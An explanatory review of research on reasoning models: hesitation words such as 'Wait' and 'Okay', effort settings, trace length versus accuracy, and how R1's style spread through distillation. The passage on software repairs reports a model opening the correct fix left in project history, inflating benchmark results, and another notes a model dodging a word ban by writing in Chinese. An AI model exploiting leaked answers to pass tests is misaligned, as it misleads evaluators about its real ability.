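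Over 90% of the time, the model arrived at the same answer again or one that was also correct. In most models, fewer than 2% of the steps from one answer to the next changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, so many of these tokens were used where there was least to correct.

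This helps explain why hesitation words affect length so much more than accuracy. If a model already has the right answer, a "Wait" can add hundreds of tokens but can't improve the result.

The small gain from checking still matters in some uses. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it used about 30% fewer tokens and its average accuracy fell by 3.8 points. On the 2025 AIME it fell by 5.8. (Part of the loss may come from errors by the small model that had to detect the first answer.)

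Checking also seems to be useful in training data, mainly because it improves the model's first answer. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on traces that ended after the first answer, and on the same total amount of text from traces that continued until the same answer had come up repeatedly. Models trained on the longer traces scored about four points higher on average. Later corrections contributed only 0.3 points of that gain, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of checking per problem.

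Training the models on traces that corrected a wrong answer, instead of traces that confirmed a right one, made no clear difference to how well they corrected errors. This is good evidence for part of the by-product explanation. The models learned something useful from the longer examples, but they also copied the habit of rechecking, which helped them very little when they answered.

These findings don't cover a "Wait" that catches a slip halfway through a calculation, because Kang and colleagues count only what comes after the first complete answer. Hwang and colleagues looked at both cases by stopping traces at many points, making the model answer immediately, and measuring the probability it gave to the correct answer. In traces that ended correctly, this probability often rose suddenly instead of gradually. They call a "wait" before the jump "rethink", and it often comes before a new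 idea or a change to the current one. They call a "wait" after the jump "recall", and it typically introduces a double-check.

The same word can be more or less useful depending on the model's training. Hwang and colleagues compared s1.1, a version of s1 trained on about 1,000 traces from R1, with a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 examples. Before a large rise in the probability of the right answer, s1.1 wrote "wait" about one and a half times as often as the DeepSeek model. But a "wait" from the DeepSeek model was about four times as likely to come shortly before the rise. s1.1 seems to have learned to write the word but was worse at using it at the right moment.

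Hwang and colleagues suggest that budget forcing works because enough "wait" tokens trigger a jump. They didn't test this, and a simpler possibility is that some problems just need more attempts.

"Wait" is also more common in traces with wrong answers. In the DeepSeek model, its average probability at the start of a paragraph was 25.8% in these traces and 15.4% in traces with right answers. Hard problems would produce this pattern even if the word didn't cause errors, because they lead to both more mistakes and more attempts to fix them. The words typical of traces with wrong answers were nearly the same in three models of different sizes with the same training, and differed more between models with different training.

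The experiments by von Recum and colleagues come closer to testing what "Wait" does when something really is wrong. After they inserted an error or irrelevant text into a trace, expressions of doubt became more frequent, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Most models usually recovered and still reached the right answer.

The researchers then added "Wait" directly after the inserted text on a set of logic problems. When the inserted text was a wrong reasoning step, the share of problems that the models solved in most attempts rose by less than one percentage point. When it was the start of a trace about an unrelated topic, the share rose by 7 to 21 points, with the largest gain when the interruption came early. The researchers didn't test a different word, so "However" might have worked as well. But the difference between the two cases would fit the idea that "Wait" steers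 the models. They often recovered from a wrong step without help, but after an unrelated opening they could stay off topic for several sentences, and there "Wait" would have prompted them to return to the problem.

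## Do longer outputs give more accurate answers?

Longer outputs are usually more accurate when the extra length comes from a larger thinking budget, a limit or effort setting that governs how much a model reasons before it answers. The gains are often small after the first one or two increases in the budget, and sometimes there are none. But at a single setting, a model's long answers tend to be wrong more often than its short ones, mostly because hard questions lead to both long answers and mistakes.

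Words like "Okay" and "Wait" mainly affect how much a model writes, so their usefulness depends largely on whether the extra text makes answers more accurate.

### Why long answers are wrong more often

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and a model takes it twice.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 500 tokens each, 90% right | 4,000 tokens each, 20% right |
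| Large budget | 1,000 tokens each, 95% right | 8,000 tokens each, 40% right |

The larger budget helps with both kinds of question, raising the number of right answers from 110 to 135. With that budget, right answers average about 3,100 tokens and wrong ones about 7,500. Going back to the small budget would lose 25 right answers, even though someone who saw only those two averages might conclude that the outputs are too long.

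*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) found that wrong answers were, on average, more than twice as long as right ones. Su and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters. On a large set of competition maths problems, right answers averaged 2,460 tokens for one model and 2,907 for the other, while wrong answers averaged 6,106 and 6,521. These averages mix easy and hard questions, so they can't show that longer outputs make answers less accurate. Every answer was also limited to about 8,000 tokens, so many of the wrong ones were probably just unfinished.

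That harder problems produce longer answers is easy to confirm when researchers can set the difficulty themselves. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four simple tasks to five models trained on R1's output, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. One task was to add up a list of numbers, and another was to pick out the item at a given position in a list. The lists had between 2 and 500 items. Among right answers, length grew roughly as a power of the number of items, n:

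length = A × n^α

When models picked an item from a list, answer length grew as the list length raised to the power α, with α between 0.52 and 0.57. Doubling the list therefore made the answer about 1.45 times as long, and going from 10 items to 500 made it almost nine times as long. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, so the problems with longer answers also had more mistakes. The length measurements cover only right answers, so the growth isn't just the result of models writing more when they fail to solve a problem.

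Larger models could handle much longer lists. In the addition task, the smallest model's accuracy had fallen most of the way to its floor when the list reached about 26 numbers, and the largest model's when it reached about 364. But Laber and colleagues found little sign that larger models wrote shorter solutions. They suggest two possible reasons: a procedure such as adding up a list may need a certain number of steps whichever model carries it out, or training may not explicitly reward using fewer tokens.

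Comparisons between models are just as easy to misread. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on computer-use tasks. When each model's effort was raised from low to high, five did significantly better, four stayed about the same and one did worse. Yet across the models, whose reasoning tokens per round varied 16-fold, those that reasoned more tended to pass less often (a correlation of −0.70). That correlation alone doesn't show that a model would do better by reasoning less.

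### What do higher effort settings add?

Scaling test-time compute means using more computation when a model answers, instead of when it is trained. In 2024, Snell and colleagues showed that this can substitute for making the model larger. *The Price of Thought* (Chen and Wang, 2026) summarises that result as holding only when the extra computation is well allocated and the checking of candidate answers works.

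Developers now offer the choice as a setting. Raschka (2026) notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, comes in three sizes with five or six effort settings each. To measure what these settings do, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave each model in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, a high-school math competition, ten times at each setting, without tools.

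| AIME 2026 | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7% | 72.3% | 86.3% | 96.7% | 97.3% |

For the GPT-5.6 models, the largest gain by far comes from turning reasoning on at all. Beyond the low setting, Sol, the strongest of the three, gains almost nothing, while the weaker Luna gains another 21 points. Sonnet 5 did slightly better with no reasoning than with a little. Turning reasoning off removes the trace, but a model can still work through the problem in its visible answer, which may be what Sonnet 5 did.

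These curves flatten partly because the problems have become too easy. *PetriBench*, by Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026), contains harder problems that a program can generate at any size. They involve Petri nets, diagrams in which counters move between places according to fixed rules. (The counters are usually called "tokens", but they are unrelated to a language model's tokens.) In one type of question, the model must find the smallest number of moves that brings a given number of counters to a given place. In another, it must count the different arrangements the net can reach within a few moves. The table shows results for the hardest of three difficulty levels, where random guessing would score about 25%.

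| Hard Petri nets | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.3% | 59.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.3% | 31.5% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.1% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.6% | 55.0% | 56.5% |

Sol's accuracy was still rising steeply at the highest setting tested. On the easiest level, the same two steps raised it only from 82.7% to 96.4%. The gain depends on the model as well as the difficulty. Opus 5 gained nothing from the last step, though it was still getting more than a quarter of the hard problems wrong, and Grok 4.6 gained little from either step. Setting names don't help much with comparing models, because similarly named settings can use very different numbers of tokens.

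Stronger models also tend to gain less from higher reasoning effort on tasks that need little reasoning. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Raising effort from low to the highest setting added 0.6 points for GPT-5.5, which was already at 95.0%, and more than seven points for the much weaker GPT-5 Nano. Grok 4.3 lost 0.2 points.

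### What does the extra effort cost?

Sun and colleagues found that raising a model's effort setting increases its cost even on easy tasks, which it would ideally still finish quickly. They looked only at tasks that a model solved at every setting, so extra effort couldn't have improved its success rate. On command-line tasks, going from low to extra high multiplied the average cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Sonnet 5. In the most extreme case among all their models and tests, the highest average cost was 42 times the lowest. They describe effort as acting like "a fixed multiplier on computation" rather than a budget that the model uses only if it needs to.

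In tasks with many steps, part of the cost comes from longer sessions. On a set of software repairs that Sol always solved, the number of model calls rose from about 15 to 28, and each call had to process a longer history. Longer sessions also sometimes made it expensive to turn reasoning off. Luna needed 21.5 calls per task without reasoning and 5.4 with a little, so it cost more than four times as much without reasoning.

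Sun and colleagues also had Sonnet 5 label the steps in many of these sessions, including its own, and found more checking at higher effort. On command-line tasks that Sonnet 5 passed at both the lowest and highest settings, its average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On those it failed at both, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. The additional checks didn't change the result in either group.

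The software repair tasks came from real projects, and the models' copies still contained each project's later history, including the correct repair. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the correct repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high, which made high effort look much better than it was. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access.

| GPT-5.6 Sol, 44 software repairs | Low | Extra high |
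|---|---|---|
| Correct repair still in the history | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| History removed | 59.1% | 59.1% |

Sol's whole gain from effort disappeared without the history. All eight models in the study did better at their highest setting than at their lowest reasoning setting when the history was in place, but only five did without it. Some of those five still improved a lot (DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 54.5% to 72.7%), so effort can also help with real repairs. However, an effort curve alone doesn't show where the improvement comes from.

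These results make it hard to attribute the gains from higher effort to the extra tokens themselves. A model on a high setting writes more, but it also checks more and tries different methods. If extra computation were enough by itself to explain the gains, long runs of filler should also help a lot, but on Opus 4.5 counting to 3,000 did no better than counting to 300.

### Does more effort lose questions that less effort solved?

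Longer outputs sometimes seem to give more accurate answers. Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines, solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. It gained 21 questions and lost 5. A question counted as lost if the model solved it at least once in four attempts at low effort but failed all four at medium.

But luck can produce many such losses. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a question on each attempt at either effort setting, it has a 76% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts and a 24% chance of failing all four. The chance that it solves the question at least once at lower effort but fails all four attempts at higher effort is therefore 0.76 × 0.24, or about 18%. Using repeated runs of another coding test, Sun and colleagues found that losses occurred about as often as expected by chance,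 so they don't treat them as evidence that higher effort makes particular tasks harder.

One proposed method starts at the lowest setting and moves to the highest only if a check shows the answer is wrong. This did at least as well as always using the highest setting, but it relies on a trustworthy check and gives the model two attempts at the questions that are hardest for it.

### When more reasoning adds nothing or does harm

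Small drops in accuracy at the highest effort setting are fairly common, but a drop of a point or two is weak evidence that the extra effort does harm. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports a small drop for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond and another for GPT-5.2 on a programming test. In Sun and colleagues' AIME results, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 97.3% at high effort and 95.3% at maximum, but the margins of error overlap. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test in which models organise scattered information, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 1.0 point lower when it moved to high effort and used 12% more tokens. The plausible range for that change was −3.0 to +0.7 points, and scores on single tasks changed no more than they did between identical runs.

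Financial decisions are a harder test of whether reasoning helps, because the model gets no sign of whether its reasoning is right. Chen and Wang had three models score 100 American stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024, then simulated buying the ten highest-ranked stocks and betting against the ten lowest. They compared each model's lowest reasoning setting with a higher one, labelled "low", using three kinds of input: market figures, news, and news with the company names removed. None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain from the higher setting.

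The results were too noisy to show that reasoning is useless, either. The largest estimate was a gain of 6.2 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per day, with a plausible range from −7.2 to +19.6. There was also hardly any reasoning to test in one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, which used about 370,000 reasoning tokens in total. Even if all of them came from the low setting, that is only about 90 tokens for each task of scoring 25 stocks. DeepSeek's model averaged more than 20,000 per task across its three reasoning settings.

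The study's clearest sign of harm comes from DeepSeek's model. Chen and Wang repeated some of the tests three times on a sample of 48 days. With company names removed from the news, the model did 9.0 basis points per day worse with low reasoning than with none, and the plausible range was entirely negative. But over the full year, it did 1.4 basis points better with low reasoning, also with a wide range, so the harm may have been specific to those days. For the other two models, the direction of the effect changed from one repeat to the next.

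*Quant-Arena* (2026), another trading test, similarly found that the highest effort setting gave the best score for only three of nine models. The models had about four settings each (38 in total), so the highest would be best for two or three of them by chance even if effort made no difference.

A limit on the number of actions can also make reasoning harmful. In the computer-use tasks, only Gemini 3.5 Flash got worse with more reasoning effort, and its pass rate fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. According to *CLASHarness*, the model got stuck in reasoning loops that used up its steps, and it reached the 20-step limit in 91.9% of its failed rounds. More reasoning might have been harmless if the limit had been higher.

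### Tasks designed to make reasoning backfire

The best evidence that reasoning itself can do harm comes from Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They wrote trivial questions whose answer is always 2 and added irrelevant material. In a typical one, the model is told that you have an apple and an orange, given a few statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits you have.

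With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. As Claude Opus 4's reasoning budget grew, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, or to about 80% when the irrelevant material was Python code. In the traces, the model first writes about the irrelevant details, then mentions the simple answer, and then often returns to the details and bases its answer on them. What it has already written about probabilities makes further text about probabilities more likely.

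The effect depends on the model and the task. With a larger reasoning budget, OpenAI's o3 stayed about as accurate on the probability version and improved on the Python version. In another task, which was to predict students' grades from information about them, some models relied more on plausible but misleading details when they reasoned longer. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt largely fixed this. On ordinary arithmetic tests, including the grade-school problems of GSM8K, Gema and colleagues found no harm from longer reasoning. All the models date from 2025, so newer ones may be less easily distracted, but the experiments show that more reasoning can make a capable model worse at something it can already do.

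### Comparing answers to the same question

Because a model's output varies, researchers can ask it the same question several times and compare the long answers with the short ones, which removes the effect of question difficulty. Gema and colleagues sampled five answers per question, sorted them by length, and calculated accuracy separately for the shortest answers, the second shortest, and so on. Each group therefore covered the same questions.

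On the questions about fruit, accuracy varied more with the length of a model's answers than with its budget. With five irrelevant statements in the question, R1's accuracy fell from about 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but it hardly changed when the researchers varied R1's budget. On logic puzzles, Opus 4 did better with a larger budget, but its longer answers were less accurate than its shorter ones.

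Longer answers are probably wrong more often because models write more when an attempt goes badly. Suppose a model's first idea usually works, and it then finishes in 3,000 tokens. If the idea fails, the model starts again and needs 8,000, and half of those second attempts also fail. Its long answers will be wrong more often than its short ones, but stopping it at 3,000 tokens would lower its accuracy by cutting off the second attempts that succeed. Comparing answers to the same question controls for how hard the question is, but not for how badly a particular attempt is going. Von Recum and colleagues found that models express more doubt when an error is inserted into their trace, so at least some of the extra length is probably a reaction to mistakes.

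Su and colleagues sorted their ten answers to each question in the same way. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, accuracy rose with length and then fell, peaking in the second or fourth shortest group. In the fourth combination, the shortest answers were the most accurate. The initial rise suggests that very short answers leave something out. The later fall is harder to interpret because the longest group must also contain the most truncated answers.

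In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen3 models on maths problems and grouped the problems by how often a model solved them. They compared the length of each answer with the length of the model's correct answers to the same problem. On problems that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy was highest for answers near the average length of the correct ones and lower for shorter or longer answers. On easier and harder problems, length made little difference to accuracy.

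Part of this pattern comes from the method. If a model answers a question correctly in at least three quarters of its attempts, or at most a quarter, length can make less difference to accuracy. The method also partly creates the peak, because it centres the scale on the correct answers. If a question has only two correct answers, for example, both always lie within one standard deviation of their average length, so any answer farther away must be wrong, even if length has no effect.

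The finding about the hardest questions is more plausible, since more text won't help a model that lacks a method. He, Zhou and colleagues cite a similar earlier result. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) reported that ordinary models can beat reasoning models on easy questions and that both fail on very complex ones. But whether a question is too hard depends on the model and its reasoning budget. Sol did barely better than guessing on hard Petri nets at medium effort but solved most of them at extra high effort.

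The Petri net experiments also show how much the result depends on which answers are grouped together. When Koussios and colleagues combined all their models and effort settings, answers with longer reasoning were correct more often, because the stronger configurations tended to reason for longer. Most of the relationship disappeared once they controlled for differences between models and between questions.

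| | What the raw comparison mixes | Longer outputs in the raw comparison | After controlling for the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Easy and hard questions | Less accurate | Accuracy usually rises, then falls |
| *CLASHarness* | Ten different models | Less accurate | More effort helps five models and harms one |
| Koussios and colleagues | Models, settings and questions | More accurate | Little relationship, except in one task |

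The exception was finding the smallest number of moves, where longer answers to the same question were still more often right. Koussios and colleagues suggest that following one line of search deeper helps with this kind of problem, whereas counting every reachable arrangement requires breadth. A model that stops searching early may miss the best route.

### How much of a trace comes after the answer is settled?

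Even if a long trace leads to the right answer, the model may not have needed all of it. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in each trace after which the answer stops changing. They used forced completion, which meant cutting off a finished trace after each sentence in turn, adding the marker that ends the reasoning and the first words of an answer, and recording which answer the model gave.

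For example, a trace of eight sentences might produce the answers C, C, B, C, D, D, D, D. The answer last changes at the fifth sentence, so the tokens in the last three sentences come after the answer has settled. Brief changes like the switch to B happened about three times per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions, and Datta and colleagues also report results with them smoothed out.

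They tested five open models, one of them at two effort settings. The ranges below cover all six configurations, without smoothing.

| Task | Traces in which the answer never changed | Share of tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50–68% | 35–47% |
| Numerical maths answers | 8–31% | 25–51% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 16–65% |
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% | 24–53% |

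Datta and colleagues report that about half of the tokens come after the answer last changes. A simple average of their results is a bit lower, at 42% without smoothing and 43% with it. These shares seem to leave out the traces in which the answer never changed. One model chose the same tool throughout in 97.7% of cases, yet its reported share is only 41%. If the unchanged traces were included, nearly all of its tokens would come after the answer had settled.

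In those unchanged traces, the model gave the same answer before writing anything as it did after the opener, the restatement and the reasoning. This was common on multiple-choice questions but much less common on maths problems, where most traces changed the answer at least once.

The share of tokens that come after the answer has settled, whether it is half or some other figure, is an upper limit on what a model could save by stopping earlier. To save all of them, the software would have to stop at the last change to the answer, which it can only identify after seeing the rest of the trace. Suppose a model always checks its answer and finds a mistake one time in twenty. Forced completion counts the other nineteen checks as tokens after the answer has settled, but removing all the checks would also remove the correction.

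Forced completion can also make an answer look settled too early, and even a settled answer may still be wrong. On a question with four options, a model that is only guessing will match its later, reasoned answer about a quarter of the time. The method also records only which answer the model gives, so it would miss reasoning that raised the model's confidence from 30% to 95% without changing the answer.

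Stopping early works to some extent. Datta and colleagues trained a simple detector to predict, from the network's internal results, whether the current answer would also be the final one. With Qwen3-4B, stopping when the detector predicted this saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Saving 1,000 tokens on maths problems lowered accuracy by about four points. Kang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they stopped Qwen3-8B at the first answer it wrote.

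The answer also settled well before the end on much harder tests, including the 2026 AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. On average, between 32% and 67% of the tokens came after the answer last changed. Datta and colleagues didn't test the largest models or much longer traces, so the share may differ for those.

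## Where did models learn to sound hesitant?

DeepSeek reports that R1 learned to reason from example traces that people had helped rewrite to sound like someone thinking aloud, partly because users enjoy that style. Many other open models then trained on R1's output and picked up the same style. The word "wait" probably doesn't come only from rewritten examples, since R1-Zero started using it during reinforcement learning, without any example responses.

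### How DeepSeek rewrote its examples

R1-Zero could solve hard problems, but its traces were difficult to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek turned them into examples for R1:

1. DeepSeek collected thousands of problems and had R1-Zero write several traces for each.
2. It kept traces that were readable and ended in the correct answer.
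3. Human annotators rewrote some of these in "a more natural, human conversational style".
4. A language model rewrote more traces, using the annotators' versions as a guide.
5. People checked the results.

DeepSeek preferred first-person traces that begin by comprehending the problem and then reason in detail, reflecting and checking along the way. This describes a style rather than specific words, but a very natural way to write in that style is to start with "Okay, so I need to find", restate the problem and add a "Hmm".

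DeepSeek calls its motivation for making R1's reasoning read like a person's own thoughts "primarily product-driven", because users tend to find such responses more intuitive and engaging. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided first-person pronouns, while R1 writes "I" more often. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style could make users trust the model too much, and attributes the vivid reasoning patterns mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" rather than human-like intelligence.

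This is unusually direct evidence for the by-product explanation, at least for R1's chatty openers and first-person tone, though the wording may still influence the model's output. It doesn't show how much of the hesitation the rewriting added, because R1-Zero's original outputs already contained some.

DeepSeek treated the visible answers almost the opposite way, having a model write them from the traces with instructions to be concise, avoid colloquial language and start with the solution. So the contrast between R1's rambling traces and its tidy answers is at least partly deliberate.

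During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek rewarded R1 for writing its trace in a single language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward left maths performance about the same and slightly lowered coding performance. DeepSeek used it anyway because people prefer the more readable traces.

### The 800,000 later examples

After the first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the model write new traces and kept about 600,000 that reached correct answers. It removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It then added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.

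DeepSeek then fine-tuned its original base model on the whole set, instead of further training the model that had written the traces. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no post-training, so the conversational style had to reach the final model through the text of the examples. Selecting traces with correct answers wouldn't have removed that style, because a trace that begins with a useless "Okay" can still end with the right answer.

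For some of the other tasks, DeepSeek-V3 followed style rules when writing the traces. It had to use short paragraphs and a conversational tone, avoid technical formatting, and begin by considering who the user is and what they need, including unstated needs. The poem example, which starts with "Okay, I need to help the user", follows these rules closely. DeepSeek describes the rules together with the non-reasoning examples, so they may not have applied to the maths traces.

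DeepSeek reports that these traces help the model interpret requests by identifying format constraints and clarifying what the user wants. This is plausible, since the poem's required ending, "was tentacles all along", appears in the trace before any other planning. But DeepSeek gives no figures for the benefit, and a plain list of requirements might have helped just as much.

For trivial sums, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 write short traces by imitating two samples. One begins "I need to add the numbers 5 and 4" and reaches 9 in the next sentence. Neither contains "Okay" or "Hmm". For a message like "hello", DeepSeek left out the trace. These exceptions don't seem to have generalised very far, since R1 still wrote a long preamble to the robe problem.

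### How the style spread

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples, and other developers used R1's output in similar ways. Yang and colleagues point out that many public training sets, such as OpenR1-Math-220k, come from reasoning models and contain those models' usual openings. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, for example, learned from traces that begin with "Okay".

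The mix of reasoning activities carries over along with the wording. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) compared how models divide their text between activities such as analysing, exploring and verifying. The smallest of DeepSeek's six models, with 1.5 billion parameters, divided its text much as R1 did.

Some people who assembled training data even selected for tentative words. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) describes the scoring rule behind LIMO, a small collection of reasoning examples:

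| What raises the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Length in words | 30% |
| Frequency of "perhaps" and "might" | 25% |
| Frequency of "therefore" and "since" | 25% |
| Frequency of "check" and "verify" | 20% |

This rule gives a trace a higher score the more often it contains "perhaps", whether or not the doubt affects the reasoning that follows. The rule could well select for careful reasoning, but it also trains the model to sound tentative.

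### The same model with and without R1's examples

In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B. They fine-tuned one on R1's responses to 920 old AIME problems, without removing the incorrect responses. Other researchers had trained the rest with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, using no example traces.

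| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.8% | 1,148 |
| 920 R1 responses | 61.2% | 13,975 |
| Reinforcement learning: DAPO-32B | 50.6% | 7,916 |
| Reinforcement learning: ORZ-32B | 41.9% | 10,174 |
| Reinforcement learning: SimpleRL-32B | 27.3% | 1,182 |

The R1-trained model often used words like "wait" and "maybe", at about the same rate as R1. DAPO-32B and the base model almost never used them. On one problem, the R1-trained model began "Okay, so I need to find" and soon added "Hmm, that sounds a bit complicated", while DAPO-32B began "To approach this math problem step by step".

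This is good evidence that a model can learn the hesitant style from fewer than a thousand examples. DAPO-32B writes thousands of tokens of fairly successful reasoning with almost no hesitation words. But reinforcement learning sometimes changes the style, since R1-Zero, which started from a much larger base model, learned to write "wait".

The examples taught the model more than which words to use. When Hu and colleagues prevented the R1-trained model from writing its most distinctive words, its accuracy fell from 61.2% to 50.3% on the 2024 AIME, but by only about two points on the easier MATH-500. The model also tried a different approach less often, with the average falling from 7.9 to 4.4 times per AIME response, as counted by GPT-4o. It still changed course sometimes, and in one trace it got around the ban by writing expressions of doubt in Chinese.

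Some of the lost accuracy may come from banning ordinary words such as "but" and "me". Still, NoWait had a similar effect on the smaller Qwen3 models, which had also learned mainly by imitation.

### Learning the style before the skill

Smaller models can learn to sound careful without becoming more accurate. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models with up to 14 billion parameters on between 8,000 and 220,000 of R1's correct reasoning traces. They used a keyword list and GPT-4o-mini to identify responses containing self-reflection. In the Qwen models, the share of these responses rose from under 5% to about 75% after training on only 8,000 traces.

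Accuracy fell at the same time. Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma-3-1B kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy on three sets of maths problems. Even Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 50% to 45%, but by 16,000 traces it was well above its starting point. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 11% after all 220,000 traces, still below its original 14%.

On chains of simple arithmetic, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy dropped by 30% after training on the first 8,000 traces, while its average response grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. Models at this stage often repeated "wait", restated equations, and then made similar mistakes. With more training, responses became shorter and more accurate. Luo and colleagues suspect that the models first imitate superficial patterns and only later learn the structure of the reasoning. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes a similar problem,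 in which small distilled models repeat themselves and reflect so much that they never give an answer.

The models answered the same questions before and after training, so the rapid change in style is clear, but it is less clear that the style caused the drop in accuracy. Responses with reflection were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without, but hard problems could explain both the reflection and the length. Some responses may also have reached the 16,384-token limit.

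The results also seem to conflict with those of Hu and colleagues, whose model improved enormously after training on 920 traces. Two differences could explain this: their model was more than twice the size of the largest in *Through the Valley*, and it was a base model, whereas the others had already been trained to follow instructions. In both experiments, a small amount of data was enough to transfer the hesitant style, whether or not it made the model better at maths.

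### Replacing "Okay" with "chicken"

If "Okay" works because of the examples it appeared in, another word in the same examples should work too. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Olmo-3-7B, whose training data is public. That data includes reasoning traces written by other models, and 83% of these traces begin with "Okay". Olmo trains on them before post-training, so even a base model may already have learned the style.

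The researchers took an earlier version of Olmo and trained it twice on 10 billion tokens, once with the original text and once with every "okay" replaced by "chicken". They then made each model begin its answers to the MATH-500 problems with "Chicken":

- The model trained on the original text got 2.4% right. On one factorisation problem, it invented a different problem about chicken nuggets.
- The model trained on the edited text got 37.2% right, nearly the same as the 38.3% it got when it began with "Okay".

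"Okay" still worked in the edited model because it had already helped before this stage of training. To remove its effect, Wang and colleagues had to give it a new association, so they replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. After training on these documents, the model responded to "Okay" by writing another question instead of solving the one it was given, and got 0.2% right.

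These experiments change only the training text, so they are stronger evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons between finished models. "Okay" leads the model to continue with careful reasoning because the two appeared together in its training data, not because the word itself is especially suited to starting a solution. The unedited Olmo model used phrases about checking its work in 97% of responses that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To", which were closer to textbook solutions.

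Where the word appears also matters. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised Olmo's accuracy from 38% to about 70%. Inserting it from the third paragraph on lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%, perhaps because the model was already writing a different kind of text.

The effect isn't universal. Wang and colleagues found no opener that helped Llama-3.1-8B, possibly because its training data contained different kinds of reasoning. They showed the effect of editing training data in only two small models, Olmo and SmolLM3.

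### Do other model families sound the same?

Published openings fit this account fairly well.

| Model | How it learned to reason | How a trace begins |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning without examples | "To solve the equation" |
| DAPO-32B | Reinforcement learning without examples | "To approach this math problem" |
| R1 | Rewritten examples and reinforcement learning | "Okay, so" |
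| Qwen3-8B | Mainly imitation of larger models | "Okay" |
| DASD-4B-Thinking | Examples that begin with "We need" | "We need" |

The openings for R1-Zero and DAPO-32B each come from one printed trace, and the models had different prompts, which may have affected their first words.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b writes much less than R1. In *Learning to Reason*, Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025) had both models solve the same maths problems and kept 242,000 that both got right. R1's responses averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss's about 3,500. The researchers then trained two 12-billion-parameter models on each set of responses. On grade-school problems, one of them, Mistral-Nemo, used 3,883 tokens after training on R1's responses and 609 after training on gpt-oss's. With either training set, it solved about the same share of the problems at least once in eight attempts.

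Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, ran a similar comparison with about 500,000 problems and measured average accuracy, a stricter measure than one success in eight attempts. All four student models did better after learning from gpt-oss than from R1, three by about five points and Llama-3.1-8B by 21. R1 often starts on a new idea without following it far, and its students learned to do the same.

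Much of R1's text also seems to teach very little. After training, one student model assigned more than 90% probability to about three quarters of the tokens in R1's traces. When Li and colleagues deleted random steps from the training traces, models trained on gpt-oss traces got much worse, while those trained on R1 traces hardly changed and sometimes improved. Removing the R1 traces with the most switches between ideas raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME by as much as 5.1 points.

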